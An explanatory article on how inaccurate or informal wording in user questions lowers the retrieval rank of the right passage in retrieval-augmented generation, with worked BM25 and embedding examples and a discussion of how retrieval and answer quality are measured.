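# How inaccurate wording in user questions degrades retrieval-augmented generation

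## What happens between a user's question and the answer?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A search component first finds passages in a collection of documents, and the model then writes an answer from the question and those passages. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and described such a system built over Wikipedia. A language model on its own is hard to update and sometimes produces fluent falsehoods. RAG helps with both problems because the documents are easy to update and readers can check answers against them. A company can also use RAG to answer questions from private documents that no public model has seen in training.

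Retrieval-augmented generation depends on the search finding the right passage, and the search has little besides the user's words to work with. People who don't know a subject well rarely use the terms in its manuals or regulations, and even people who do know it may choose a different term from the one in the passage. Following one question through a system shows where this mismatch causes trouble.

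### From the documents to the answer

Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, tested RAG on over 100 manuals for naval systems at the shipbuilder Fincantieri, each with hundreds of procedures. One entry covers a pump, its desalinator (which removes salt from seawater) and the accelerometers (which measure vibration). The symptom is that "vibration values for one or more accelerometers are not present" on the ship's consoles while the pump is running. The possible cause is a loose or damaged signal cable, and the remedy is to check and restore the cable. Suppose an operator sees the blank readings and wants that remedy.

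Long before the operator types anything, software cuts the documents into chunks, pieces of text that the system indexes and retrieves as units. Rossi and colleagues tried chunks of 400, 800 and 1,000 characters. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. The accelerometer entry runs to roughly 400 characters, so a 400-character chunk holds at most one such entry, and a badly placed cut puts the symptom in one chunk and the remedy in the next. Longer chunks make that less likely but mix the entry with its neighbours. The right chunk is the one that contains the answer to a given question (papers often call it the "gold" passage).

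Next, the software indexes the chunks so that the retriever can quickly compare them with a question. The retriever is the component that scores and ranks the chunks, and there are two main types.

A lexical retriever scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question, and the standard scoring method is BM25. If the operator types "accelerometers" and "vibration values", every chunk containing those words scores higher. *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, 1990) illustrates the weakness of matching words with a made-up search for "computer-based information look-up". A method that counts shared words misses a document that is exactly what the searcher wants, because its index terms include "access" and "retrieval" but none of the words in the search. The same method returns a document about something else because it contains both "information" and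 "computer".

A dense retriever turns the question and every chunk into vectors, also called embeddings. Each vector is a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map, and the retriever ranks chunks by how close their vectors are to the question's. Deerwester and colleagues built an early relative of this method, based on which words occur together. If "access" and "retrieval" each occur in 100 documents, and 95 of the documents with "access" also contain "retrieval", then a document that contains "access" but not "retrieval" is probably still a fair result for a search on "retrieval". From such patterns, they computed about 100 numbers for each document and placed searches in the same space. Current dense retrievers compute their vectors with neural networks instead. Lewis and colleagues used one network for passages and another for questions, and started from an existing retriever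 already trained to match questions with passages containing their answers.

A dense retriever can find a chunk that shares no words with the question, but wording still matters because different words give a different vector, which may lie nearer to another chunk. In a ship's manuals, for example, the accelerometer symptom has a second entry with a different cause, a faulty sensor that the operator should replace. A third entry, about a start button that does nothing, also mentions the pump and the desalinator.

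Once every chunk has a score, the system keeps only the k highest-ranked ones, called the top k. Rossi and colleagues set k to four, and Lewis and colleagues trained their system with five or ten. A retrieval is a hit if the right chunk is in the top k and a miss otherwise. When k is four, a right chunk ranked fifth contributes nothing to the answer, even if its score is just below that of the fourth. The retriever usually returns k chunks for every question, even when the best ones available are poor matches.

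The retrieved chunks then go into the prompt, the text that the language model receives. The ship system puts them before the question. The 2020 system instead joined the question to each passage separately and combined the resulting probabilities into one answer. In both systems, a language model called the generator writes the answer as the last step. When this works, the ship's operator reads an instruction to check the cable between the accelerometer panel and the automation system.

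The system uses the operator's wording twice, first as the search query and then in the prompt, alongside the search results. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) describe the same arrangement in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, where both the retriever and the generator receive the user's query. Inaccurate wording can cause a separate problem at each step. If the operator writes about "shaking" and the retriever ranks the accelerometer entry too low, the generator never receives the remedy. If the entry does make the top four, the generator still has to connect "shaking" with "vibration values" and distinguish the entry from nearly identical ones. Changing only the search query does not fix this second problem.

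### Kinds of inaccurate question

Rossi and colleagues call a question accurate when it uses the manual's terminology, and inaccurate when its terms are imprecise. They made their inaccurate questions by replacing technical terms with more generic synonyms. "Inaccurate" is also a useful term for any question that asks for the same thing as an accurate one but departs from the documents' wording. Such a question can be perfectly good English, because accuracy here is judged against the wording of the documents.

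There are at least five ways to depart from that standard. Applied to the accelerometer entry, they look like this:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| (Accurate question) | What should I do if the vibration values for one or more accelerometers are not present? |
| Paraphrase | One or more accelerometers have stopped giving vibration values. How do I fix that? |
| Synonym | What should I do if the vibration readings for one or more accelerometers are missing? |
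| Vaguer term | What should I do if the values for a component are not present? |
| Everyday for official register | The thing that measures the shaking shows nothing, what now? |
| Typing error | What should I do if the vibraton values for one or more acelerometers are not present? |

Real questions mix these features freely, but researchers have produced most of them on purpose, usually by having a language model rewrite questions from a standard test set. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) turned a plain question about the author of the novel *Dolores Claiborne* into "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" They also added typing errors ("ecome extinct" for "become extinct") and made rough paraphrases by translating questions into Afrikaans and back. Perçin and colleagues had a model ask when the Cannes film festival "might" be held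 and replace specific words with general ones, such as "rapper" with "artist". In another set of rewrites, they padded the request for the festival's dates with praise of the festival and its picturesque setting.

Questions and documents can differ in register, the kind of language a text uses, and either may be the more formal. A tenant may ask about "moving out" when the official text says "termination of tenancy". Cao and colleagues rewrote a casual question about who stars in a film to ask "which individuals have been cast in leading roles", wording that would be inaccurate for a collection of casual web pages. They point out that questions in standard test sets tend to be more formal and better formed than what people type to language models, so scores on those sets may overstate how well a system performs in use.

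Vague terms can make even an accurately worded question hard to answer. Rossi and colleagues reviewed the answers and attributed some of the failures to words like "component", "pipelines" and "leaks". A question about a leaking pump, for instance, leaves open whether the seals or the pipe fittings are at fault. The "component" question, about an assembly that "appears loose or uneven", came from the accurate set, so it isn't inaccurate by the definition above. It was still hard because a generic word fits many procedures, whoever wrote it. Matching the manual's wording helps most where that wording is distinctive.

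A vague term can also widen what a question asks. "Artist" covers both rappers and painters, so a question that had one correct answer may now have several. If the wording is loose enough, it becomes a different question, and a system that answers the new question has made no mistake. Cao and colleagues count a rewrite as keeping its meaning if a human would assign the same correct answer to both versions. They discarded rewrites that scored too low on a similarity measure, then checked 250 of the remaining questions by hand. The original answer still held for 94.67% of them, so about one rewrite in twenty had changed meaning, and a drop in performance on those is not due purely to wording. Some of the published examples are borderline. One original asks in what form animals store complex carbohydrates, and the polite version asks only how they store them. Translating another question into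 Afrikaans and back dropped a letter from the name of a warship, HMS Blankney, and put its construction in the present tense.

An inaccurately worded question differs from one with a false premise because it has an answer in the collection, which a reader who knew both the subject and the manual could go straight to. No chunk answers "How often should I change the oil in the accelerometer?", even if the question uses the manual's own vocabulary, because there is no oil to change. The proper response is to correct the user.

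### Why people and documents use different words

This difficulty predates language models. In the 1980s, researchers at Bell Labs wanted to know why newcomers found computer commands so hard to guess. In *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously choose for things in five areas of application, using tasks such as describing corrections to a marked-up text or picking key words for recipes. In every area, the probability that two people chose the same term for the same thing was below 0.20. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, gives the range as 0.07 to 0.18 and lists words people might type to get rid of a file: remove, delete, erase, kill, omit, destroy, lose, change and trash.

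Furnas and colleagues then simulated what happens when a designer picks one favourite word for each thing and users have to guess it. In many common situations, the users would fail 80 to 90 percent of the time. Expert cooks were not noticeably better than other people at choosing key words that others would also choose, which suggests that knowing a subject well may not help someone writing a manual choose the words readers would use.

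They proposed letting a system accept as many names for each thing as people use, which they estimated could improve success several-fold. But Brennan reports that even with 20 synonyms for one command, agreement reached only about 80 percent. More synonyms also make it more likely that people will use the same word for different things. In an application with 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15 percent of the time. A retriever faces both problems, since the user's word may be missing from the right chunk and may also appear in many wrong ones.

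These figures come from single words and short phrases, so they should not be read as failure rates for RAG. A whole question carries more information than one key word. When the same researchers gave people full descriptions of common objects, the people guessed the object correctly about 80 percent of the time. A retriever that could use a sentence as well as a person does would miss much less than the single-word figures suggest. But a full question can also be worded in many more ways. Brennan mentions a team working on database questions that listed 7,000 ways to ask about programmers who work for department managers, all with common words and syntax.

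People talking to each other avoid this problem by settling on terms as they go. In experiments that Brennan describes, partners who discussed the same object repeatedly came to use the same name for it, while people in separate conversations agreed on a name for a common object only about 10 percent of the time. The operator with the blank readings has had no such conversation with whoever wrote the manual and, like anyone asking a RAG system a first question, has to guess the writer's terms.

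RAG inherits the vocabulary problem because its first step still compares one person's words with another's, whether directly or through vectors. But the failure is now easier to miss. A mistyped command used to produce an error message, and a failed keyword search returned an empty page. A RAG system that misses the right passage still retrieves k chunks, and the generator can write a fluent answer from them. That answer is sometimes right. In the Wikipedia system of Lewis and colleagues, 11.8% of answers on one test set were correct when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Perçin and colleagues remark that users who don't know the subject may be unable to recognize confident-sounding errors. These users are also the least likely to know the documents' terms. Rossi and colleagues conclude that a system must always show its sources along with the answer. This lets the operator check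 the procedure against the manual, but a list of four retrieved chunks doesn't show whether the collection contains a better one.

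## Why does a change of wording move the right chunk down the ranking?

A chunk's rank depends on its own score and on the score of every other chunk. New wording can push the right chunk down by lowering its score, raising the scores of wrong chunks, or both. In a lexical retriever, these score changes can be traced to individual words. A dense retriever's scores change because the question's vector shifts, and working out when that shift affects the ranking takes a little geometry.

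### How BM25 loses the right chunk

BM25 takes the words of the question (its terms) one at a time, gives each chunk points for the terms it contains, and adds up the points. It ignores word order. In the version that *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) describes for a student RAG system, each term adds this much to a chunk's score:

IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A))

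Here f is the number of times the term occurs in the chunk, L is the chunk's length and A is the average length of all chunks. The settings k₁ and b are typically 1.5 and 0.75. IDF stands for inverse document frequency, a weight for how rare the term is:

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

N is the number of chunks and n is the number that contain the term. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, point out that a term adds a lot to the score if only a handful of documents contain it and almost nothing if most do.

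The rest of the formula adjusts for repetition and length. With the typical settings and a chunk of average length, one occurrence of a term counts as 1, two count as 1.43 and ten as 2.17, and the value never exceeds 2.5. One occurrence in a chunk twice the average length counts as only 0.69. If the term doesn't occur at all, f is 0 and the term adds nothing to the chunk's score, even if the chunk contains a perfect synonym.

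Software packages implement BM25 slightly differently. *BM25S* (Lù, 2024) uses the version from the search library Lucene, which omits the (k₁ + 1) from the numerator. This divides every score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

In an invented example, 1,000 chunks are all of average length, and no term occurs more than once per chunk. Each matching term then adds its IDF to a chunk's score. "Accelerometer" occurs in 4 chunks and adds 5.40 points, "desalinator" occurs in 10 and adds 4.56, and "sensor" occurs in 60 and adds 2.81. Only the right chunk contains both "accelerometer" and "desalinator", and it does not contain "sensor".

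| Terms in the question | Right chunk | Wrong chunks |
|---|---|---|
| accelerometer, desalinator | 9.96 | at most 5.40 |
| sensor | 0 | 2.81 for each of 60 chunks |
| sensor, desalinator | 4.56 | 7.36 for any chunk with both terms |
| acelerometer (misspelt), desalinator | 4.56 | 4.56 for each of 9 chunks |

The accurate question puts the right chunk far ahead. If the user writes only "sensor", 60 wrong chunks outrank the right chunk, so even passing 50 chunks to the generator instead of four would not help. If the user keeps "desalinator" in the question, the outcome depends on the nine other chunks that mention desalinators. If four of them also mention a sensor, the right chunk drops out of the top four.

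The misspelling does less damage here than the synonym. Because "acelerometer" occurs nowhere in the collection, it lowers the right chunk's score without raising any others, and the right chunk ties for first place with nine others. "Sensor" is a sensible word, but it raises the scores of 60 wrong chunks. Yang and colleagues describe the general problem that a plausible-looking search can fail because its terms also match many distractors.

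Most systems make exact matching slightly less strict by stemming, which reduces words to a common root so that "accelerometers" matches "accelerometer". When Lù added stemming, the average score on a set of standard retrieval tests rose from 38.4 to 39.7 out of 100. Stemming can't match "sensor" with "accelerometer", though.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, measured how synonyms affect retrieval from a very simple collection of 46 documents. The documents listed things people like, and each question asked who likes one particular thing. The researchers replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", and left the questions alone. BM25's performance fell by more than 89%. This is close to the worst case for BM25, because each question had only one informative term to lose, while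 a longer question usually keeps a few terms that still match. The performance of the Qwen3 embedding model, a dense retriever, fell by 38.9%, even though it doesn't need any shared words.

### How a dense retriever loses it

Dense retrievers usually compare a question vector q with a chunk vector c by cosine similarity:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

The dot product q · c multiplies the two lists of numbers position by position and adds up the results, and |q| and |c| are the lengths of the vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. As Weller and colleagues note, nearly all leading retrievers scale their vectors to length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product.

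Let g be the vector of the right chunk and d the vector of a wrong one. The right chunk ranks higher when q · g is greater than q · d, or equivalently when

q · (g − d) > 0

The left side is the right chunk's lead over that rival. The chunk vectors stay fixed after indexing, so only q changes with the user's wording. If new wording moves the question from q to q′, the lead changes by (q′ − q) · (g − d). The order reverses if this change is negative and larger in magnitude than the original lead. If the change is zero or positive, the right chunk stays ahead of that rival, and some rewordings widen its lead.

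The invented similarity scores below show how modest changes can together keep the right chunk from being retrieved. The accurate question asks about missing vibration values, and the inaccurate one asks why "the thing that measures the shaking" shows nothing.

| Chunk | Accurate question | Inaccurate question |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values, loose cable (right chunk) | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Missing values, faulty sensor | 0.80 | 0.75 |
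| Pump vibrates too much | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Pump bearing is noisy | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Pump mounting is loose | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The right chunk fell from first to fifth, so it is missed when k is four. Its similarity to the question dropped by only 0.08, and it is still a good match. But the word "shaking" made the question more similar to chunks about pumps that actually shake, so their scores rose as the right chunk's fell.

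A small movement of the question's vector can reverse the order of two similar chunks. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*). Suppose the cable chunk and the sensor chunk have a cosine of 0.95 with each other, which puts them 0.316 apart. The cable chunk's lead of 0.02 can then vanish once the question has moved 0.02 / 0.316, or about 0.063, in the direction from the cable chunk to the sensor chunk. At that point, the question still has a cosine of 0.998 with the original. A paraphrase with a cosine of 0.95 has moved five times as far, so it can easily reverse the order if enough of the movement is in that direction.

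A change of wording can lower the right text's score enough for a wrong text with closer wording to outrank it. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, searched for reworded versions of mathematics problems in a collection of 117,088. In one case, the retriever gave a score of 0.860 to a text that was identical to the query except for one flipped inequality, which made it a different problem. The correct match, which was the same problem with its variables renamed, scored 0.821 and came fourth. With light rewording, two current embedding models ranked the correct problem first in only 12.2% and 8.6% of 500 searches, but in the top ten in 97.6% and 95.2%. With heavy rewording, neither model ever ranked it first, and the top-ten figures fell to 55.4% and 21.0%.

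In at least 95% of the misses, the text that outranked the correct one shared more wording with the search. This shows that similar wording tends to win when wording and meaning conflict. The collection included decoys that kept the wording and changed the mathematics, so the number of misses is a poor guide to how often ordinary users' searches will fail.

Rashid and Kellis also ran the same embedding model, with identical weights, on two services. The two sets of vectors for the same 500 texts had an average cosine of 0.9947, a smaller difference than many rewordings would make. The results agreed on five of six retrieval measures. The exception was the top-ten measure with heavy rewording, where 18 searches came out differently. These were the cases where the correct problem and its decoys were closest.

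### What makes the lead narrow or the shift large

*TSG Suggester* (Pan, Ravva and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting at Microsoft where several of these difficulties occur together. When a cloud service fails, an engineer has to find the right troubleshooting guide quickly. The paper tests retrieval on 314 real incidents and 112 guides from 18 teams, and counts a result as correct if it matches the guide the engineer used. A plain RAG retriever put that guide first for 46.20% of incidents and in the top five for 81.20%, so it ranked the right guide second to fifth for 35% of incidents.

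One reason is that some chunks are near-duplicates. Teams at Microsoft write their guides independently, and the collection contains guides to nearly identical problems. The ship's manuals also have two entries for one accelerometer symptom. Near-duplicate chunks have similar vectors, so the difference g − d is small and mostly reflects the few details that set them apart. A question about missing vibration values doesn't mention cables or faulty sensors, so the two chunks get almost the same score, and almost any change of wording could reverse their order. Sometimes the other guide works just as well for the user, but the test of Pan and colleagues still counts it as an error.

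Long chunks on several topics have a different problem, which Pan and colleagues call embedding dilution. One vector represents the whole chunk, but only part of the chunk answers the question. In an idealized case, a chunk covers several unrelated topics equally and its vector is the average of the topics' vectors. A question that exactly matches one topic then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a chunk on two topics and 0.5 with a chunk on four. A short chunk that is only roughly about the right subject can score higher. Smaller chunks reduce the dilution but are more likely to split an entry.

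The best evidence for dilution came from an attempt to improve the guides. Pan and colleagues used a model to describe the screenshots, added the descriptions to the text and reran the same retriever. The share of incidents with the right guide in the top five fell from 81.20% to 58.56%. Many of the descriptions were generic, along the lines of "a screenshot of a monitoring dashboard", which fits much of the collection. They made the text longer without helping to distinguish the guides.

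Vague terms in a question have a similar effect. If "component" occurs in 600 of the 1,000 chunks in the BM25 example, its IDF is 0.51, less than a tenth of the IDF of "accelerometer", so matching it adds little to a chunk's score, and 600 chunks get that addition. In a dense retriever, a vague question tends to be moderately similar to many chunks. The right chunk may still score fairly well, but dozens of others do too.

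Large drops in ranking often happen when users describe symptoms and documents describe remedies. Pan and colleagues give the example of an incident report that mentions high latency (slow responses) in a region, while the guide tells the engineer to check the regional failover state, meaning whether a backup has taken over. Both texts may be precise, but they describe different aspects of the same failure, so even a good embedding model can place them far apart. A manual that lists the symptom next to the remedy avoids much of this problem, provided both end up in the same chunk.

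It is less clear how much of the trouble comes from this gap between symptom language and remedy language. Pan and colleagues tried to close it by having a language model restate each section of a guide as the problem it solves, and they organized these statements by the guide's own headings. The share of incidents with the right guide in first place rose by only 2.15 percentage points, about seven incidents, which they say is within sampling variation. The share with the right guide in the top five fell to 75.68%. If the gap were the main obstacle, the gain should have been larger, although the restatements may not have been good enough. The retriever also used Sentence-BERT, an embedding method from 2019, and newer models might work better with the original text.

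Matching names and codes made a bigger difference. When Pan and colleagues added a score for shared entities, such as service names and error codes, the first-place share rose another 6.43 points to 54.78%. They argue that this score matters most when guides are nearly tied. But the gain over the same system without entity matching was just as large for the top three (6.50 points) and the top five (6.80), so the results don't show that it helps most in close cases. They do suggest that vectors lose some of the information in exact identifiers. A user who writes "it shows some error" instead of copying the error code from the screen gives the retriever no code to match.

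### Preferences for literal matches and short passages

Dense retrievers also score chunks partly on features unrelated to whether they contain the answer. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, using pairs of passages made from Wikipedia articles. Both passages in a pair contained the same answer but differed in one respect, and each test used 250 questions. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", a passage that spelled the name "Seyhun" scored higher than the same passage with "Houshang Seyhoun". Retrievers also gave higher scores to passages that were shorter, had the answer near the start, or repeated the name from the question.

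The preference for literal matches helps users who know the right terms, but for everyone else it favors whichever chunks contain the words they used, much as BM25 does. The preference for short passages fits the account of dilution above, since Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that unrelated text "pollutes" the vector and weakens the part with the answer.

These preferences can also combine. Fayyaz and colleagues wrote passages that repeated the name from the question twice and added a sentence about the person or thing named, but left out the answer. The competing passage had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Eight retrievers ranked the passage with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases. The test was meant to be hard, and few real chunks have so many disadvantages at once. But technical documents do contain chunks similar to the passages without the answer, such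 as a table of contents that names a piece of equipment several times and gives no procedure for it.

Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, repeated the tests with six retrievers and found a statistically significant preference in 21 of 24 combinations of retriever and bias. The preference for short passages was the strongest. Both studies measure strength with a t-statistic, which divides the average difference in score by its standard error. A high value means that a retriever consistently scores one version higher, but the difference may still be too small to change many rankings. Goyal and colleagues also separate biases that depend on how question and chunk interact, such as literal matching, from biases in how the retriever encodes the chunk. Users can influence the first kind by rewording their question, but this doesn't remove unrelated text from a long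 chunk's vector.

Newer models have improved, though unevenly. Rizwan and colleagues gave models a sentence, a paraphrase of it and a distractor that shared most of its words but meant something else. Two recent embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM, almost always placed the paraphrase closer to the original sentence when the distractor swapped one named thing for another. They performed poorly when only an attribute or relation had changed, such as a colour or who was doing what to whom. If the same holds for manuals, a retriever will rarely confuse a pump with a radar, but it may well confuse a missing reading with one that is too high.

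*What the Query Remembers* (2026), a study of searches for classical Arabic poetry, gives some reason for optimism. BM25 was the only system whose success depended more on shared words than on similarity of meaning, as measured by an embedding model. On one of the two datasets, the more capable dense retrievers depended less on shared words, but this pattern is based on nine models and did not appear on the other dataset.

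Shared words aren't the only thing that can give the wrong passage a high score. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, found that eight dense retrievers gave higher scores to passages that mentioned an answer the model already rated as likely, even when the passage stated the wrong relation between the question's subject and that answer. Their tests used facts that a model may have learned in training. With a private manual, whose answers the model has never seen, the effect may be weaker or may favour whichever cause is most common elsewhere.

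### Is one vector per chunk enough?

A single vector can only hold so much, and some researchers see this as a basic limit on dense retrieval. Weller and colleagues proved a version of it. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents out of n, some question should return exactly that set, with every document in it leading every document outside it by at least 2γ. The vectors then need at least this many dimensions:

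ln(number of possible sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

With a required lead of 0.2, a million documents need at least 52 dimensions when k is 10, and 425 when k is 100. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions. Weller and colleagues argue that real models need many more dimensions than these minimums because they have to learn their vectors from language. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs patterns of relevance for which the number of dimensions needed grows exponentially with the pattern's complexity.

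But this limit concerns questions that call for many different combinations of documents. When each question has one right chunk, the same formula gives a minimum of only three dimensions for 1,000 chunks and a lead of 0.2. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) cites an older theorem which implies that if no question has more than k relevant documents, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to separate the relevant documents from the rest. For one right chunk, that is again three. The theorem doesn't guarantee large leads, however, and a change of wording can upset a correct order when the leads are tiny.

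The way trained models arrange their vectors is a more likely reason for a reworded question to miss its one right chunk than a shortage of dimensions. In the collection about people's likes, before the synonyms were added, a retriever could find both right documents for every question using vectors of only 12 dimensions, if a computer adjusted them freely. Trained embedding models with far more dimensions failed to find them all, even in the top 20 of 46 documents. Those questions used the documents' own words for the things people liked, so a dense retriever can miss the right chunk even when the user's wording matches the document's.

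## How are the position of the right chunk and the quality of the answer measured?

Accurate questions sometimes fail too, so one failed search with an inaccurate question doesn't show that the wording caused the failure. Researchers need the result of an accurate question for comparison. They also have to score the answer separately from the ranking, because a generator may misinterpret the right chunk or answer correctly without it.

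### Where the right chunk lands

These invented results are for five questions about a ship's manuals. Each question has one right chunk, and "not found" means that the retriever's list doesn't contain it.

| Subject of the question | Rank, accurate wording | Rank, inaccurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| Missing vibration values | 1 | 5 |
| Dead start button | 1 | 1 |
| Low pump pressure | 1 | 2 |
| Leaking valve | 2 | 4 |
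| Compressor oil warning | not found | not found |

The most detailed measure is the probability of finding the right chunk at each rank. With accurate wording, it is 60% for rank 1 and 20% for rank 2. With inaccurate wording, it is 20% each for ranks 1, 2, 4 and 5. Most papers condense these probabilities into a single number:

- Recall@k adds them up from rank 1 to rank k. With one right chunk per question, this is the share of questions that are hits.
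- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1 divided by the rank, so rank 1 counts as 1, rank 2 as 0.5, rank 5 as 0.2 and a chunk that isn't found as 0.
- Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) falls more gently. With one right chunk, each question scores 1 / log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 for rank 1, 0.63 for rank 2 and 0.39 for rank 5. If several chunks are relevant, perhaps to different degrees, nDCG adds up their discounted grades and divides by the total for the best possible order.

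| Measure | Accurate wording | Inaccurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Recall@4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Recall@5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MRR | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| nDCG@5 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Right chunk never found | 1 question | 1 question |

Recall@5 does not fall, although three right chunks moved down. That is reasonable if the generator receives five chunks. If it receives four, the vibration question has become a miss, and only Recall@4 shows this. MRR falls by almost half, and about half of that fall comes from the vibration question. But MRR hardly changes when a right chunk slips from fifth to sixth. The slip lowers that question's reciprocal rank by only 0.03, even though a generator that receives five chunks would no longer get the right one.

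The averages also don't show that the compressor question fails in both wordings. A recall of 0.80 over many runs could mean that one question in five always fails, or that every question fails in one run out of five. Asking again might help only in the second case. Rossi and colleagues therefore ran each question repeatedly and also counted the questions whose right chunk never reached the top four.

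Papers differ on what counts as a hit. Rossi and colleagues looked for the one chunk with the right procedure, while Cao and colleagues counted any passage that contained the answer. Searching for the answer's text saves people from labelling millions of passages, but it can count a passage that contains "1992" without answering the question, and miss one that gives the right answer in other words. Papers also differ in how they score questions that need several sources. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines recall as the fraction of relevant documents found, so finding one of two scores 0.5. In *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026), finding one of two scores 1, and a separate measure called completeness is 0 unless the retriever finds both.

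Papers on fast vector search use "recall" differently, to mean the share of the truly nearest vectors that an approximate search finds. *ANN Search* (2026) reports that answer quality barely changed on three datasets as this kind of recall fell. A search can miss several near neighbours and still find the chunk with the answer, so this result doesn't show that losing the right chunk is harmless.

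All these scores depend on correct labels. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) reports a test on five long regulatory documents, four of which had wrong page numbers for the right passages. Before the correction, one retrieval feature scored no hits on three types of question. After it, one of those types tied for the highest hit rate.

### Changing only the wording

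In a paired design, two questions that ask for the same thing and have the same right chunk differ only in wording. Rossi and colleagues wrote four questions for each of 25 procedures: an accurate one and an inaccurate one, each with and without the name of the document to look in. Cao and colleagues took 5,000 questions for each kind of rewriting from each of four datasets.

Pairing each rewrite with its original matters because some questions are harder than others in any wording. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, the Recall@5 of Cao and colleagues' ModernBERT retriever fell from 0.741 on the original questions to 0.640 on their informal rewrites. The typing-error test used a harder sample, whose originals scored 0.628, so comparing the informal rewrites with those originals would wrongly suggest that informal wording helps.

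Comparing a question with its rewrite is fair only if both have the same answer. Cao and colleagues' automatic filter kept only rewrites whose embedding similarity to the original was above 0.7. When they checked by hand, every polite rewrite kept its meaning, but only 86.7% of the rewrites with typing errors did in Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. They used a strict rule, rejecting any rewrite that changed more than two characters in a name.

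A similarity threshold is a weaker check than a human reader. It can accept a rewrite that changes a crucial detail, such as by flipping an inequality, and it discards the rewrites that an embedding model scores as least similar to the original. Dense retrievers may do worst on those rewrites, so the test may understate the loss.

Perçin and colleagues reported average similarities for their rewrites and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model-written versions had lower perplexity than the originals, so strange phrasing doesn't explain the losses. But for the ambiguous versions, they told the model to make each question "unclear to answer", and the average similarity doesn't show how many of those versions still had the original answer.

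A loss can look larger or smaller depending on whether researchers report it in percentage points or as a share of the original score. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the Contriever retriever's Recall@5 fell from 0.253 to 0.150 on informal rewrites of Bing searches from the MS MARCO dataset, a drop of 10 percentage points, or about 40% of the original score. With typing errors on PopQA, it fell from 0.594 to 0.429, which is a larger drop in points (16.5) but only 28% of the original score. A "40% drop" in one paper and a "16-point drop" in another can't be compared without the original scores.

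### Scoring the answer

Suppose the reference answer is "Replace the accelerometer". Three common automatic measures compare the words of a response with the words of the reference:

| Response | Exact match | Answer match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the accelerometer. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| You should replace the faulty accelerometer. | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Fit a new one. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do not replace the accelerometer. | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

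Exact match requires the whole response to equal the reference, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. Answer match only requires the response to contain the reference as an unbroken string. Token F1, which *Less is More for RAG* (2026) defines in full, combines precision, the share of the response's words that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the response:

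F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second response has six words, three of which match, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. The last response is the only wrong one, yet it has a higher F1 than two correct responses and passes answer match. These scoring errors are rarer when answers are names or dates, and Perçin and colleagues chose two of their datasets partly because the answers are short.

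Rewording a question can also change the form of the answer, which lowers the score on some measures. When Cao and colleagues made questions more polite, exact match fell by 44.57% on Natural Questions, while answer match changed by less than 10%. They suggest that the longer questions led the generators to give wordier answers. Across all their rewrites, the average drop was 16.52% by answer match and 41.15% by exact match, so the size of a reported drop depends heavily on the measure used.

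A language model can act as a judge and recognize that "fit a new one" is correct. It works best with a reference answer to compare against. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), metrics that scored the answer without a reference correlated only weakly with human ratings. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relationship.)

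A single judge can be unreliable even with a reference. Rossi and colleagues had a jury of three models rate how closely each response matched the documented procedure, on a scale from 1 to 10. On a trial set of 33 questions, the individual judges' correlations with human scores were only 0.34 to 0.48, while the best way of combining their ratings reached 0.69. The researchers considered this good enough to use the jury on a large scale, but it later judged inaccurate questions much less harshly than human readers did. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) excluded one measure because it was systematically unreliable with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

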